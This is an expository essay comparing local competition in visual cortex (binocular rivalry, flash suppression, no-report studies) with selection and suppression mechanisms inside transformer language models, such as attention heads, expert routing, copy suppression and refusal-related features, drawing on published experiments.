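Competition in V1 is mostly between similar features at nearby locations, whereas a tone can delay a letter's access to consciousness. The result of competition in V1 is a content, unlike the output of the basal ganglia, which is a permission. Activity in V1 carries the position and orientation of a line, and other areas can recover both from it. The difference between a content and a permission therefore does not distinguish local visual competition from the workspace.

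There is a serious objection to the claim that the result of local competition in V1 is not broadcast. V1 sends signals to many other visual areas, which in turn influence memory, speech and movement. If the winning signal eventually reaches all of these, it is hard to see why that should not count as broadcast.

When two sets of moving stripes overlap, people and some MT neurons respond to the direction of the whole pattern. Busse and colleagues simulated an MT neuron that computed this direction by adding up V1 activity with fixed weights. When one set of stripes had a contrast of 75 per cent and the other 25, competition in V1 nearly removed the response to the fainter set. The simulated neuron then responded mostly to the motion of the stronger set and largely lost its ability to represent the motion of the whole pattern. The result of the local competition had reached another area, but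 only as a changed input to the same fixed sum, which is not flexible use.

The objection succeeds against any account that relies on counting recipients. Appealing to location doesn't help much either. *A Normalization Circuit Underlying Coding of Spatial Attention* reports that 232 of 236 units in part of the monkey prefrontal cortex responded less to several stimuli together than the sum of their responses to each alone, and roughly at the average of those responses. This kind of suppression therefore also occurs in a region where workspace neurons are supposed to be plentiful.

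V1 still differs from the workspace in two ways. It passes on thousands of local results at once, including those from partly suppressed neurons, while the workspace is supposed to broadcast one selected content. The workspace's recipients must also be able to use that content flexibly, and an anaesthetised cat shows no sign of this, even though its V1 neurons still compete.

Local competition can still prevent access by removing a content early. If V1 almost stops responding to faint stripes, later areas receive very little signal about them. This fits experiments in which people need more contrast to detect a pattern when another is laid over it. The competition then helps determine what a person cannot see, but it does not give the winner access. Rivalry between the eyes is harder to explain this way, because people mostly see one picture at a time even though either would be easy to see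 alone.

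## Binocular rivalry: local competition that settles what is seen

Binocular rivalry occurs when each eye views a different picture in the same place. If the left eye views a face and the right eye a house, the person usually sees only the face for a few seconds, then only the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes.

Local competition is hardest to separate from competition for conscious access in binocular rivalry, because competition between populations of visual neurons seems to decide what a person experiences.

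Blake and Logothetis (2002), in their review *Visual Competition*, describe how little control people have over which picture they see. With long practice, people can change the rhythm of the alternation by attending to one picture, but they cannot keep it in view permanently. They also cannot deliberately use a cue in the suppressed picture to direct their attention, although a sudden movement there can bring the picture back into view.

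### One switch, step by step

The standard explanation combines mutual inhibition with adaptation, the gradual weakening of a neuron's response as it keeps firing. Suppose one population of neurons responds to the left eye's picture and another to the right eye's. In a simplified model, each population follows the rule

activity = max(0, input − 1.5 × rival's activity − own adaptation)

Activity changes within a fraction of a second, while adaptation builds up and fades over seconds. Inhibition of 1.5 is strong enough to make the competition winner-take-all. Let each picture supply an input of 10, and let the left population start ahead, with no adaptation on either side:

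| Left's adaptation | Left's activity | Right's input after inhibition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | right is silent |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | right is silent |
| 3.4 | 6.6 | 0.1 | right starts to fire |

Once the right population starts to fire, it reduces the inhibition it receives from the left one. Within moments its activity rises to 10 and the left one stops firing, so the person now sees the right eye's picture. The right population then begins to adapt while the left one recovers, and eventually the left one takes over again.

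The model would switch at regular intervals, whereas real turns vary unpredictably in length, so full models add random noise. The simple version correctly predicts that a stronger picture spends less time out of view. If the right eye's picture supplies an input of 12, its population breaks through when the left population's adaptation passes 2 instead of 3.3. Blake and Logothetis report this effect for brighter, higher-contrast and moving pictures. But the model also predicts that a stronger picture will stay in view longer each time, which barely happened in the experiments they review.

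Meaningful context keeps an image visible for longer at a time but does not bring it back from suppression any sooner, which is the opposite of the effect of strength. A patch of stripes, for example, stays visible longer when it continues a larger pattern around it. Blake and Logothetis conclude that dominance and suppression depend on different neural processes, which a model with a single pair of neural populations cannot capture.

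### Competition between eyes and between patterns

Researchers long disagreed about whether rivalry is between the two eyes or between the two pictures. Some evidence suggests it is between the eyes. While one eye's picture is suppressed from view, people have trouble detecting almost any faint spot or pattern shown to that eye, whether or not it resembles the picture. Their sensitivity falls to between a half and a third of normal. If only the picture were suppressed, an unrelated spot should be as easy to see as usual.

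Other evidence suggests that the patterns compete. In a demonstration that Blake and Logothetis reproduce, each eye gets half of a bullseye joined to half of a set of horizontal lines. People often see a whole bullseye or a complete set of lines. To do so, they must see part of each eye's picture at the same time, which could not happen if one eye's entire picture won.

Recordings from monkeys are also evidence that rivalry is more than a contest between the eyes. For *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), Leopold and Logothetis recorded from early visual cortex in monkeys trained to report which of two gratings they saw. The activity of some neurons followed these reports, but the results did not fit the idea that rivalry is simply inhibition between V1 neurons that each serve one eye. The share of neurons that follow the percept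 also grows along the visual pathway. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception* (2000), Polonsky, Blake and colleagues give the share as about 20 per cent in V1 and V2, 40 per cent in the middle areas MT and V4, and 90 per cent in the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises objects.

Brain scans suggest a larger role for V1 than the monkey recordings do. Polonsky and colleagues found that activity in human V1 rose and fell with what people saw, and that these changes were about 55 per cent as large as when the researchers physically swapped the pictures. Frank Tong and Stephen Engel scanned the part of V1 that corresponds to one eye's blind spot and so receives signals only from the other eye. The changes there during rivalry were as large as those from swapping the pictures. Some of the disagreement with the monkey recordings may arise because scanners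 measure blood flow, which can change when signals arrive from higher areas even if the firing of V1 neurons does not.

Blake and Logothetis therefore propose a hybrid account that divides rivalry into four operations: registering that the eyes' signals conflict, promoting one coherent picture, suppressing the parts that do not fit, and alternating over time. Different levels of the visual system could carry out different operations. *Neural representations of competing stimuli along the dorsal and ventral visual pathways* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examines a related hypothesis, that competition between the eyes gradually gives way to competition between patterns as signals move through the cortex.

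Monocular rivalry is a weaker form of competition, in which both eyes look at the same two overlaid gratings and the gratings take turns appearing clearer. Buckthought, Jessula and Mendola (2011), in *Bistable Percepts in the Brain*, compared it with binocular rivalry in six people. Both kinds alternated at similar rates, but the weaker grating faded far more in binocular rivalry, where each eye saw a different grating. At the highest contrast, it disappeared almost completely in binocular rivalry, while the alternation in monocular rivalry was hard to see. Patterns can therefore compete without a conflict between the eyes, but this conflict seems to be what removes the losing pattern from view.

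The competition is also local in space. With large pictures, people may see patches of each, and when one picture takes over, it usually spreads in a wave from one point. Something must coordinate these local competitions when a person sees a whole face or a whole house. Yan, Qian and Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent processes synchronize local competitions into coherent perception in binocular rivalry*, attribute the coordination to recurrent processing, in which signals travel backwards as well as forwards.

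### Rivalry under anaesthesia

If competition in V1 is enough to settle what is seen, it should stop, or at least change, when an animal sees nothing. Researchers have tested this with binocular flash suppression, in which they show a picture to one eye and add a different picture to the other eye about a second later. An awake viewer sees the new picture, and the old one disappears from view although it is still being shown. Reversing the order in which the pictures appear reverses what the viewer sees, even though each eye ends up with the same picture as before.

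Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from V1 in two anaesthetised macaques and two awake ones that only had to keep their eyes on a central point. They compared pairs of trials that ended with identical pictures. Activity differed between such trials at 24 per cent of the recording sites that responded to the pictures in the awake monkeys (88 of 364) and at 65 per cent of sites in the anaesthetised monkeys (20 of 31). The effect was similar in size, at 25 per cent of the effect of physically changing the picture in the awake monkeys and 28 per cent in the anaesthetised ones.

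The higher share of sites does not mean that anaesthesia strengthens rivalry, because the anaesthetised and awake monkeys saw different stimuli. Bahmani and colleagues showed the anaesthetised monkeys large pictures for two seconds at a time, chosen from a set of 50 because they produced very different responses. The awake monkeys saw small gratings for one second at a time. The similar size of the effect is more informative. It suggests that this part of flash suppression does not need signals from the higher areas that anaesthesia disrupts.

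But adaptation could produce some of the same effect without competition. By the time the second picture appears, neurons that respond to the first have been firing for a second or two, so they would respond less to the final pair than if their preferred picture had come second.

In *Rivalry-Like Neural Activity in Primary Visual Cortex in Anesthetized Monkeys* (2016), Xu and colleagues showed unchanging, conflicting gratings to the two eyes of anaesthetised macaques and imaged the surface of V1. Activity shifted back and forth between cells that favour the left eye and cells that favour the right. If the monkeys were unconscious, as seems reasonable to assume, local competition can produce alternating winners without anyone seeing either grating. The imaging cannot show whether the shifts would have been strong enough to determine what an awake monkey saw.

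### What early visual cortex contributes

Early visual cortex might start rivalry even if it does not resolve it. One proposal is that conflicting pictures reduce firing across V1, and that this weak response leaves the system unstable. Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?*, tested this proposal with 91 groups of V1 neurons in two awake macaques. When conflicting gratings were shown to both eyes at once, the neurons fired less between 150 and 250 milliseconds later than they did when only their preferred eye was shown a grating.

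The proposal predicts the same drop in flash suppression, which also leads to rivalry. Carlson and colleagues showed one eye a grating for 800 milliseconds, then added either a conflicting grating or, as a control, a matching one to the other eye. The neurons fired more between 50 and 150 milliseconds when the gratings conflicted than when they matched, and the predicted drop did not appear.

General suppression in V1 therefore cannot be necessary for every kind of rivalry. Carlson and colleagues suggest that adaptation causes flash suppression by weakening only the cells tuned to the first grating and the eye that viewed it. This would also explain why people reliably see the new picture. However, the monkeys did not report what they saw, and the greater firing may be partly due to the control condition, in which the neurons had already adapted to the same grating in the other eye.

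*Circuit dynamics of binocular conflict in mouse primary visual cortex* (Montgomery, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) identifies some of the cells involved. Awake mice saw a different grating with each eye, and the two gratings differed either in the position of their stripes or in their orientation. When the positions differed, V1 neurons fired less between 40 and 80 milliseconds after the gratings appeared. When the orientations differed, as in most rivalry experiments, the neurons fired more between 100 and 200 milliseconds, while inhibitory somatostatin cells became less active. This may be another case of disinhibition.

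Both kinds of conflict reduced the electrical potential that an electrode records from many cells together, although firing fell in one and rose in the other, so a weaker combined signal is poor evidence that neurons have been suppressed. The experiment shows that V1 responds to a conflict between the eyes within a fifth of a second, and that different conflicts engage different circuits. Montgomery and colleagues did not measure what the mice perceived, so the experiment does not show how mice choose between the two gratings or whether they experience rivalry at all.

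### Competing patterns that nobody can see

Experiments can remove the visible conflict in people who are awake. Neuroscience News' *Human Early Visual Cortex Subconsciously Resolves Invisible Conflicts* (2016) describes one by Jinyou Zou, Sheng He and Peng Zhang. They showed each eye a grating of red and green stripes, with the two gratings at right angles to each other. They swapped the colours at 30 hertz, fast enough that the colours blended and both gratings looked like the same plain yellow disc.

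After looking at the invisible stripes, people misjudged the tilt of visible lines, as they do after looking at visible stripes. Scans showed clear activity in early visual cortex but very little in the parietal and frontal cortex. An invisible grating also competed with a faint visible grating in the other eye, more strongly than a plain disc that looked the same. When Zou and colleagues replaced a plain disc with an invisible grating, nobody noticed the change, but about 200 milliseconds later the grating was suppressing signals from the other eye.

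They then kept showing invisible gratings to both eyes and briefly presented small test stimuli to one eye at a time. The results suggested that rivalry continued, although the viewers saw a steady yellow disc throughout. This is strong evidence that rivalry between the eyes can continue without awareness of what is competing. The evidence goes further than the results from anaesthetised monkeys because these viewers could say what they saw.

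It also shows that a pattern can win the competition without conscious access. People could not report the stripe direction of whichever invisible grating was winning at a given moment, but the winner still affected how well they noticed visible test stimuli in each eye. The competition thus controlled how strongly each eye's signals were passed on.

### Rivalry without attention

Rivalry may not require visibility, but it seems to depend heavily on attention. Researchers can track the brain's responses to both pictures at once by making them flicker at different rates, because each rate produces its own signal in scalp recordings. In attentive viewers, one signal grows as the other shrinks, in time with what the person reports seeing. According to work summarised in *Dichoptic vision in the absence of attention* (Qian, Ling and Brascamp, 2019), both signals are present together when a demanding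 task draws attention elsewhere. Other signs of regular alternation disappear too.

Qian and colleagues tested whether the brain merges the two pictures in that case, as it might if they no longer compete. They showed the two eyes gratings that drifted in different directions and measured the motion aftereffect, the illusion that a still pattern is drifting after a person has watched something move. They chose the gratings so that a merged pattern would produce an aftereffect in one direction and two separate gratings would produce it in another. The eight people in the main analysis, two of them researchers on the study, either attended to the gratings or looked for the letter X in a rapid stream at the centre.

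Even when people attended to the letters, the aftereffects were those of separate gratings. Qian and colleagues conclude that without attention, the brain processes both eyes' pictures equally, without merging them or making them compete. The aftereffect alone cannot establish all of this, because gratings that took turns on the screen in the control condition also counted as separate. The claim that alternation stops therefore depends on the earlier recordings.

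In the simplified model, attention could have this effect by strengthening inhibition. If inattention lowered the strength of inhibition from 1.5 to 0.5, then without adaptation both populations would settle at an activity of about 6.7, and each would reduce the other's activity without silencing it. Attention would then be one of the conditions that allow one population to silence the other.

This is hard to reconcile with alternation under anaesthesia, since an anaesthetised monkey is not attending to anything. Perhaps attending to the letters actively weakens the response to the gratings, and anaesthesia does not. Or the slow shifts in V1 under anaesthesia may be only one component of rivalry, too weak to take over the rest of the visual system. The invisible gratings are easier to explain, because people can attend to a disc without seeing the stripes in it.

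### When nobody reports the switch

According to global workspace theory, activity should change beyond visual cortex when one picture replaces another, because new content has entered the workspace. Early brain scans seemed to support this. Blake and Logothetis describe a study in which right frontal and parietal areas became active when people's perception switched, and the researchers suggested that these areas might start the switch. But people in such experiments press a button at every switch, and deciding to press it also involves the frontal cortex.

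In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues studied rivalry with and without asking people to press a button to report what they saw. When stripes drift in opposite directions in the two eyes, the eyes reflexively follow the stripes that the person sees, so the researchers could tell from eye movements which image was dominant. They compared rivalry with a replay in which the images actually changed. Frontal areas were more active during rivalry than during the replay when people reported switches, but this difference largely disappeared when people only watched. Differences in visual and parietal areas remained.

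People who only watch may still notice each switch and think about it. In 2015, Jan Brascamp, Randolph Blake and Tomas Knapen avoided this by showing each eye moving dots so similar that viewers could not tell when perception switched from one eye's dots to the other's. Switches still occurred, but they produced hardly any frontal or parietal response. This is good evidence that the frontal cortex does not have to start a switch.

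The result is weaker evidence against workspace theory. If people cannot tell that what they see has changed, then by the functional definition nothing new has become available for report, so the theory does not predict ignition. Someone who thinks that their experience changed anyway will see the result as a serious problem for the theory, but the experiment cannot show whether it did, because participants had no way to report the change.

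A scanner can also miss a signal that individual neurons carry. If neighbouring prefrontal neurons respond most strongly to opposite percepts, total activity may stay the same when perception switches. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded from many prefrontal neurons at once in macaques that did not report anything, and inferred from the animals' eye movements which direction of motion they saw. They could decode that direction from the neurons' activity. So the prefrontal cortex receives some of the winning content without a report, although its activity may follow a competition already settled in visual cortex.

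Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao used a related method in *A new no-report paradigm* (2020) to study neurons that respond to faces in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. Many of these neurons followed the inferred percept, so the button press had not caused the earlier result there. But Hesse and Tsao could identify both the visible picture and the suppressed one from the combined activity of many cells. Information about the suppressed picture therefore remained even in an area where most cells follow what the animal sees.

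### Deciding access or preparing the candidates

These experiments allow two interpretations of the local competition. It may be part of the competition for conscious access, which would then be spread across the visual system instead of confined to a single point of entry. Or it may only change how strong each candidate is when a later process selects among them.

A picture that loses the contest within the visual system also loses many of the uses that define conscious access, which favours the idea that the contest is part of access. In the studies that Blake and Logothetis review, a suppressed picture could still produce a full tilt aftereffect, so early visual cortex went on processing it. But it no longer made related pictures or words easier to recognise, and people could not use it to guide their attention. In brain areas that respond most to faces or houses, activity changed as much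 during rivalry as when the pictures were actually shown and removed, which suggests that the contest was largely over by that stage of processing. If attention makes the contest produce a single winner, that also supports the idea that the contest is part of access.

Experiments with anaesthetised monkeys and invisible gratings support the idea that early competition only prepares candidates. In both, signals from the two eyes compete, but the winner does not become available for report. The bullseye made from two half-pictures also fits, because the brain can combine winning pieces from both eyes, so what the person sees is not decided by one eye winning outright. If face-selective cells still carry information about the suppressed picture, a later process could in principle have selected it.

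The contest between the eyes in V1 is better read as preparation for the competition for access than as part of it. It can remove a picture from view, but so can closing one eye, which isn't part of that competition either. The contest between whole patterns in later visual areas has a stronger claim to be part of it. The competing patterns are recognisable contents, the outcome usually matches what the viewer can report, and none of the experiments under anaesthesia or with invisible gratings shows this contest being settled without conscious access. Clear evidence against the claim would be activity for a face prevailing over activity for a house throughout the inferotemporal cortex of an awake, attentive person who still cannot say which of the two is there.

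## Selection and suppression inside transformer layers

In the rivalry experiments without reports, researchers had to infer from a monkey's eye movements which picture it saw. A transformer is easier to inspect, because anyone with full access to the model can record every number it computes, change one and run it again. Researchers have studied several selection and suppression mechanisms this way, and most resemble a brain circuit in some respects.

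### Attention as a contest between positions

An attention head determines how much information to bring to the current token from each position in the text so far. The current position supplies a vector called a query, and every available position supplies two more, a key and a value. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results gives that position's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

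w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

Here s_j is the score of position j, w_j is its weight, and the sum covers all available positions. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each position's value by its weight, sums the results and writes a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream at the current position.

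Softmax is closely related to divisive normalization, a model of suppression in the visual cortex. In both, strengthening one candidate's input weakens the output for all the others. But softmax has no counterpart to the constant σ, so its weights always add up to 1. If all three scores are very low but equal, each position still gets a third of the weight, whereas visual neurons with very little drive barely respond. If σ is negligible, doubling every drive leaves the normalized responses unchanged, but doubling the softmax scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.87. Scaling up the scores therefore pushes a head towards winner-take-all, although no weight ever reaches exactly zero.

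The robot model of the basal ganglia multiplied each behaviour's motor commands by a gate and added up the results, which is nearly the same arithmetic as an attention head's. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the positions a head draws on are completely separable from the information it moves. The weights, like the robot's gates, control how much of each value gets through. However, the basal ganglia favour the current winner, which stops an animal from dithering, while a head calculates its weights afresh for each token, with nothing in the formula to favour the previous winner.

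GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often studied because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it runs 144 of these contests at every token position. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel, and they add their outputs to the same residual stream. One head can give most of its weight to a name while another gives most to a comma, and the stream receives both results. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, discusses the worry that transformers have no attentional competition for a limited bottleneck. Although positions clearly compete within each head, the heads do not compete with one another for a single place.

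### Choosing which experts run

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a set of smaller networks, called experts, replaces a layer's single feedforward block. A small component called a router calculates a score for each expert from the vector at the current token position. Only the few experts with the highest scores process that token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted according to their scores. If two experts run with scores of 2 and 1, a softmax over the pair gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Skipping the other experts saves computation.

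A mixture-of-experts router makes a similar kind of choice to the basal ganglia. It determines which experts may run, but the information they process comes from the residual stream, so the router's output is mainly a gating signal.

The two systems score candidates differently. The robot's five behaviours all calculated motor commands and sent in bids before the gates blocked the losers. An expert calculates nothing unless it is selected, so the router has to score it from the token's vector alone. Engineers also commonly train routers to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no expert goes unused, whereas an animal has no reason to divide its time evenly between feeding and fleeing.

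Each layer with experts has its own router, so a model with 60 such layers makes 60 separate selections for every token, with no central selector. A selection in one layer can affect later selections only by changing the residual stream. The argument that distant competitors should share a central switch therefore applies at most within a layer.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that expert routing is not a global workspace. The experts share one representational space and the router picks them token by token, so there is no limited store that admits one content and no broadcast of that content back to separate modules. The point about admission is convincing, because the router selects which networks process a content, not which content the other systems receive, as a workspace would. The point about broadcast is less convincing, because the chosen experts add their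 outputs to the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

### Heads that suppress a word

Some attention heads make a word less likely to appear in the output. Researchers first studied them in detail in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time.

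Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that account for most of this behavior. Some detect that a name has appeared twice. Others, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Four inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to John and more to Mary.

Two more heads gave weight to names as the name movers do, but unexpectedly lowered the scores of those names, which made the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help hedge the model's predictions, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

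McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying one of these heads on ordinary text. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love". The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head gives a high weight to the earlier "love". It then lowers the score of "love" in the output. Suppose "love", "war" and a third word have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The final softmax gives "war" a probability of 0.24. If the head lowers the score of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 0.58, although its score has not changed. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained.

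A later attention head suppresses "love" because earlier components have already made it a strong candidate. "War" gains as a result, much as a suppressed rival becomes free to respond in lateral inhibition, but "love" and "war" do not inhibit each other here. The process is more like the inhibition in masked-arrow experiments, where the brain seems to inhibit a hand movement that an unseen arrow has partly prepared. However, the brain's inhibition develops over time and can interact with the activity that caused it, while the head acts once for each token and cannot influence the layers before it.

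Copy suppression also makes the model less sensitive to damage. When researchers disable the main name movers, much of the prediction that the two negative heads would suppress disappears, so those heads suppress less. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this reduced suppression accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation by later parts of the model. Some of the rest comes from backup heads, which normally contribute little but copy the correct name when the main name movers are disabled.

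The four inhibition heads influence where a name mover gets its information. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that each head sends its signal mainly along one or two directions in the residual stream. By adjusting the signal along a single direction, they could make a name mover avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to draw on the name in a particular position. The signal therefore helps determine which name is used, and the name mover copies that name to the output.

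This signalling has a limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small could recall the right object from a list. The model marks an object's place in the list with a signal confined to three dimensions, which become crowded as lists get longer. The researchers often improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent by altering this signal. A narrow channel between two kinds of head can therefore limit capacity without a global workspace.

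### Copying first, suppression later

The GPT-2 studies describe a finished model, so they do not show how suppression develops. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) investigated this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at 154 points during training. The paper concentrates on the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and uses the same kind of sentence about Mary and John.

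The models got worse at the task before they got better. At its lowest point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32 per cent of sentences, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving throughout this period.

A set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with an average from sentences without a repeated name, all three models shifted towards the correct answer. When they swapped the name the heads were drawing on, the heads' contribution shifted towards the substitute. This is good evidence that the heads were copying a particular name rather than responding to repetition in general.

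The suppressing head developed later. In the smallest model, the head that would eventually do most to suppress the repeated name gave less than 1 per cent of its weight to the second mention of that name at the low point. A thousand steps later the figure was 85 per cent, and by the end of training it was 93 per cent. Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the fully trained head's parameters into the model at its low point:

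| Model size | Accuracy after transplant | Share of the eventual improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 69% | 35% |
| 410 million | 89% | 68% |
| 1 billion | 81% | 41% |

The share recovered measures how strongly the model favours the correct name, not accuracy. The transplants show that what this one head learns is enough to reverse many of the early mistakes. But the finished models do not depend entirely on this head. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled it at the end of training, the models favoured the correct name less strongly but still favoured it in 78 to 99 per cent of sentences.

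The cortex has cell types that specialise in inhibition, whereas a transformer starts with heads that could learn to either raise or lower a word's score. Adding inhibition by design may not help much. Leon's *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that several additions to small networks, including lateral inhibition, had only small or inconsistent benefits.

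It is unclear why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is a copied name to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another model family, but did not show that the same mechanism caused them. Their detailed account covers one artificial task in models that are tiny by current standards.

### Telling a model not to mention something

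Users can also request suppression directly in a prompt. People told not to think about a white bear often think about it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained simple classifiers to detect 17 concept categories in the residual stream. Then they told the model to avoid a concept and excluded any answers that mentioned it.

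The classifiers detected forbidden concepts much more easily than concepts the prompt had not raised. The difference remained when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, so the presence of a word like "knives" in a prompt that forbids mentioning knives cannot fully explain it.

At the last token, traces of a forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas traces of a concept that the prompt only mentioned stayed strong in later layers. However, traces of the forbidden concept were still easy to detect in nearly every layer when averaged over all token positions. The model therefore seems to weaken the concept near the point where its answer begins while still representing it elsewhere.

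On average, attention heads gave slightly less weight to the forbidden words than to words that the prompt simply mentioned. A few heads did the opposite, including one in layer 14 that gave the forbidden words about 7 percentage points more. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that specialised heads process the forbidden concept. But a higher weight does not show what a head does with the information, and the head could just as well be helping to keep the word out of the answer.

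The answers stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that had never raised it. For example, a description of a kitchen without knives might still include chopping boards. So suppressing a word does not remove all of the concept's influence. During rivalry, the monkey's face-selective cells also still carry information about the picture it does not see. But the forbidden words remain in the prompt, where any later head can draw on them, while a viewer can't deliberately consult a suppressed picture.

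### Declining unless a name is familiar

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what leads its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer a question or say it does not know. They described the model's activity in terms of features, internal patterns that respond to recognisable concepts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of such a person. The conversational format activates a group of "can't answer" features regardless of the question, and these promote an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Other features associated with Jordan can then produce the answer "basketball".

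To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. Instead of an apology, the model produced the name of a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The features allowed an answer without supplying one, as a permission signal should. The rats with a silenced substantia nigra were similar, except that their brains still had accurate information about where to bite.

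Something similar can happen without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer.

Both this circuit and the basal ganglia have a part that is active by default and must be inhibited before a response can go ahead. But the output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit the movement centres directly, while the "can't answer" features in Claude promote a competing response, the apology, which then scores higher than any sport. Removing these features makes the answer more likely mainly by lowering the apology's score.

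*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) describes something closer to the second inhibitory step in the brain. Certain directions in a model's activity indicate whether it recognises a name. These directions can disrupt later attention heads that normally move facts about a person to the final token, so they can block the content itself. Changing them made the model refuse to answer questions about people it recognised, or invent facts about people it didn't. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in a model before chat training, but the same directions also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

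The Anthropic account is incomplete. To get an effect, the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels of activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer a question about Jordan.

### Gates learned from a memory task

The basal ganglia may also control which information enters working memory and which stored item influences behaviour. Transformers have no separate working memory or built-in gates of this kind. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small transformer would learn similar gates from a task that needed them.

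The task has two memory registers that each hold one symbol. At each step, the transformer receives a register, a symbol and an instruction to store or ignore. It has to output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. A "store" instruction then replaces the old symbol with the new one, while "ignore" leaves the register unchanged. The transformer had only two layers with two heads each and no feedforward blocks, but it learned to answer every test question correctly.

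The model's keys worked as input gates. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention weight and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. The researchers then replaced only the keys for a stored symbol with keys from an otherwise identical step marked "ignore", and attention moved away from that symbol every time. The queries worked as output gates. Changing the register in a query made the model compare the new symbol with the contents of the other register.

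But the transformer's input gates differ from those in the brain model, where a digit that meets a closed gate never enters the limited store of working memory. The transformer keeps a representation of every symbol in the sequence, and the keys affect only which ones later queries can retrieve.

Transformers do not always solve the task this way. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models. Five answered every question correctly, and three of those quickly reached perfect scores on both tests of gating. The other 15 answered at least 94 per cent of the questions correctly, but some scored as low as 49 per cent on the gating tests, so they had probably learned a different strategy.

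Later work extends the finding beyond this small task. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small had learned, from ordinary text, position signals that also pick out an item without carrying its content. An ordinary transformer can learn the gates, but its design does not include a small shared store for them to control. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes how one group added an explicit store, the Global Key-Value Workspace, to pretrained language models.

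### Putting the questions to each mechanism

The first four of the five questions have fairly clear answers:

| Mechanism | What competes | Content or permission | Who receives it | Flexible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Token positions | Content, with weights as gates | Later components that read the head's output | Depends on those components |
| Expert routing | Expert networks | Mainly permission | The chosen experts | No, each expert applies its own fixed function |
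| Copy suppression | Possible next words | Neither, it lowers one word's score | Mostly the output scores | No |
| Inhibition heads | Names in different positions | Permission | Name movers | Very little, it redirects attention |
| Default refusal | An answer and an apology | Permission | Components that produce a response | No, it allows or blocks an answer |
| Learned gates | Symbols in the sequence | Content, with keys and queries as gates | The same-or-different comparison | Only within the task |

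On the fifth question, whether the competition runs without awareness, researchers have no evidence from language models comparable to what they have from people and animals. In people, they can compare a competition with separate evidence about awareness, such as whether someone can say which way an arrow pointed. In animals, they can use anaesthesia, which reliably makes people unconscious. For a language model, researchers don't agree on any state in which it is aware or any in which it has lost awareness.

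A model's own statements do not solve this, because it learned to talk about experience from human writing and could produce such statements whether or not it had any experience to describe. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, say that it is hard to tell whether these reports reflect a meaningful internal state or are made up. Models can also be wrong about simpler things. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer.

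Researchers could instead use the functional definition of conscious access and test whether the model can use the result of a competition for report and reasoning. This is a reasonable experiment, but it repeats the third and fourth questions, about what receives the result and whether it can be used flexibly. The masked-arrow experiments measured awareness separately, and that measurement could have turned out either way, but in a model awareness would be defined by the answers to those two questions.

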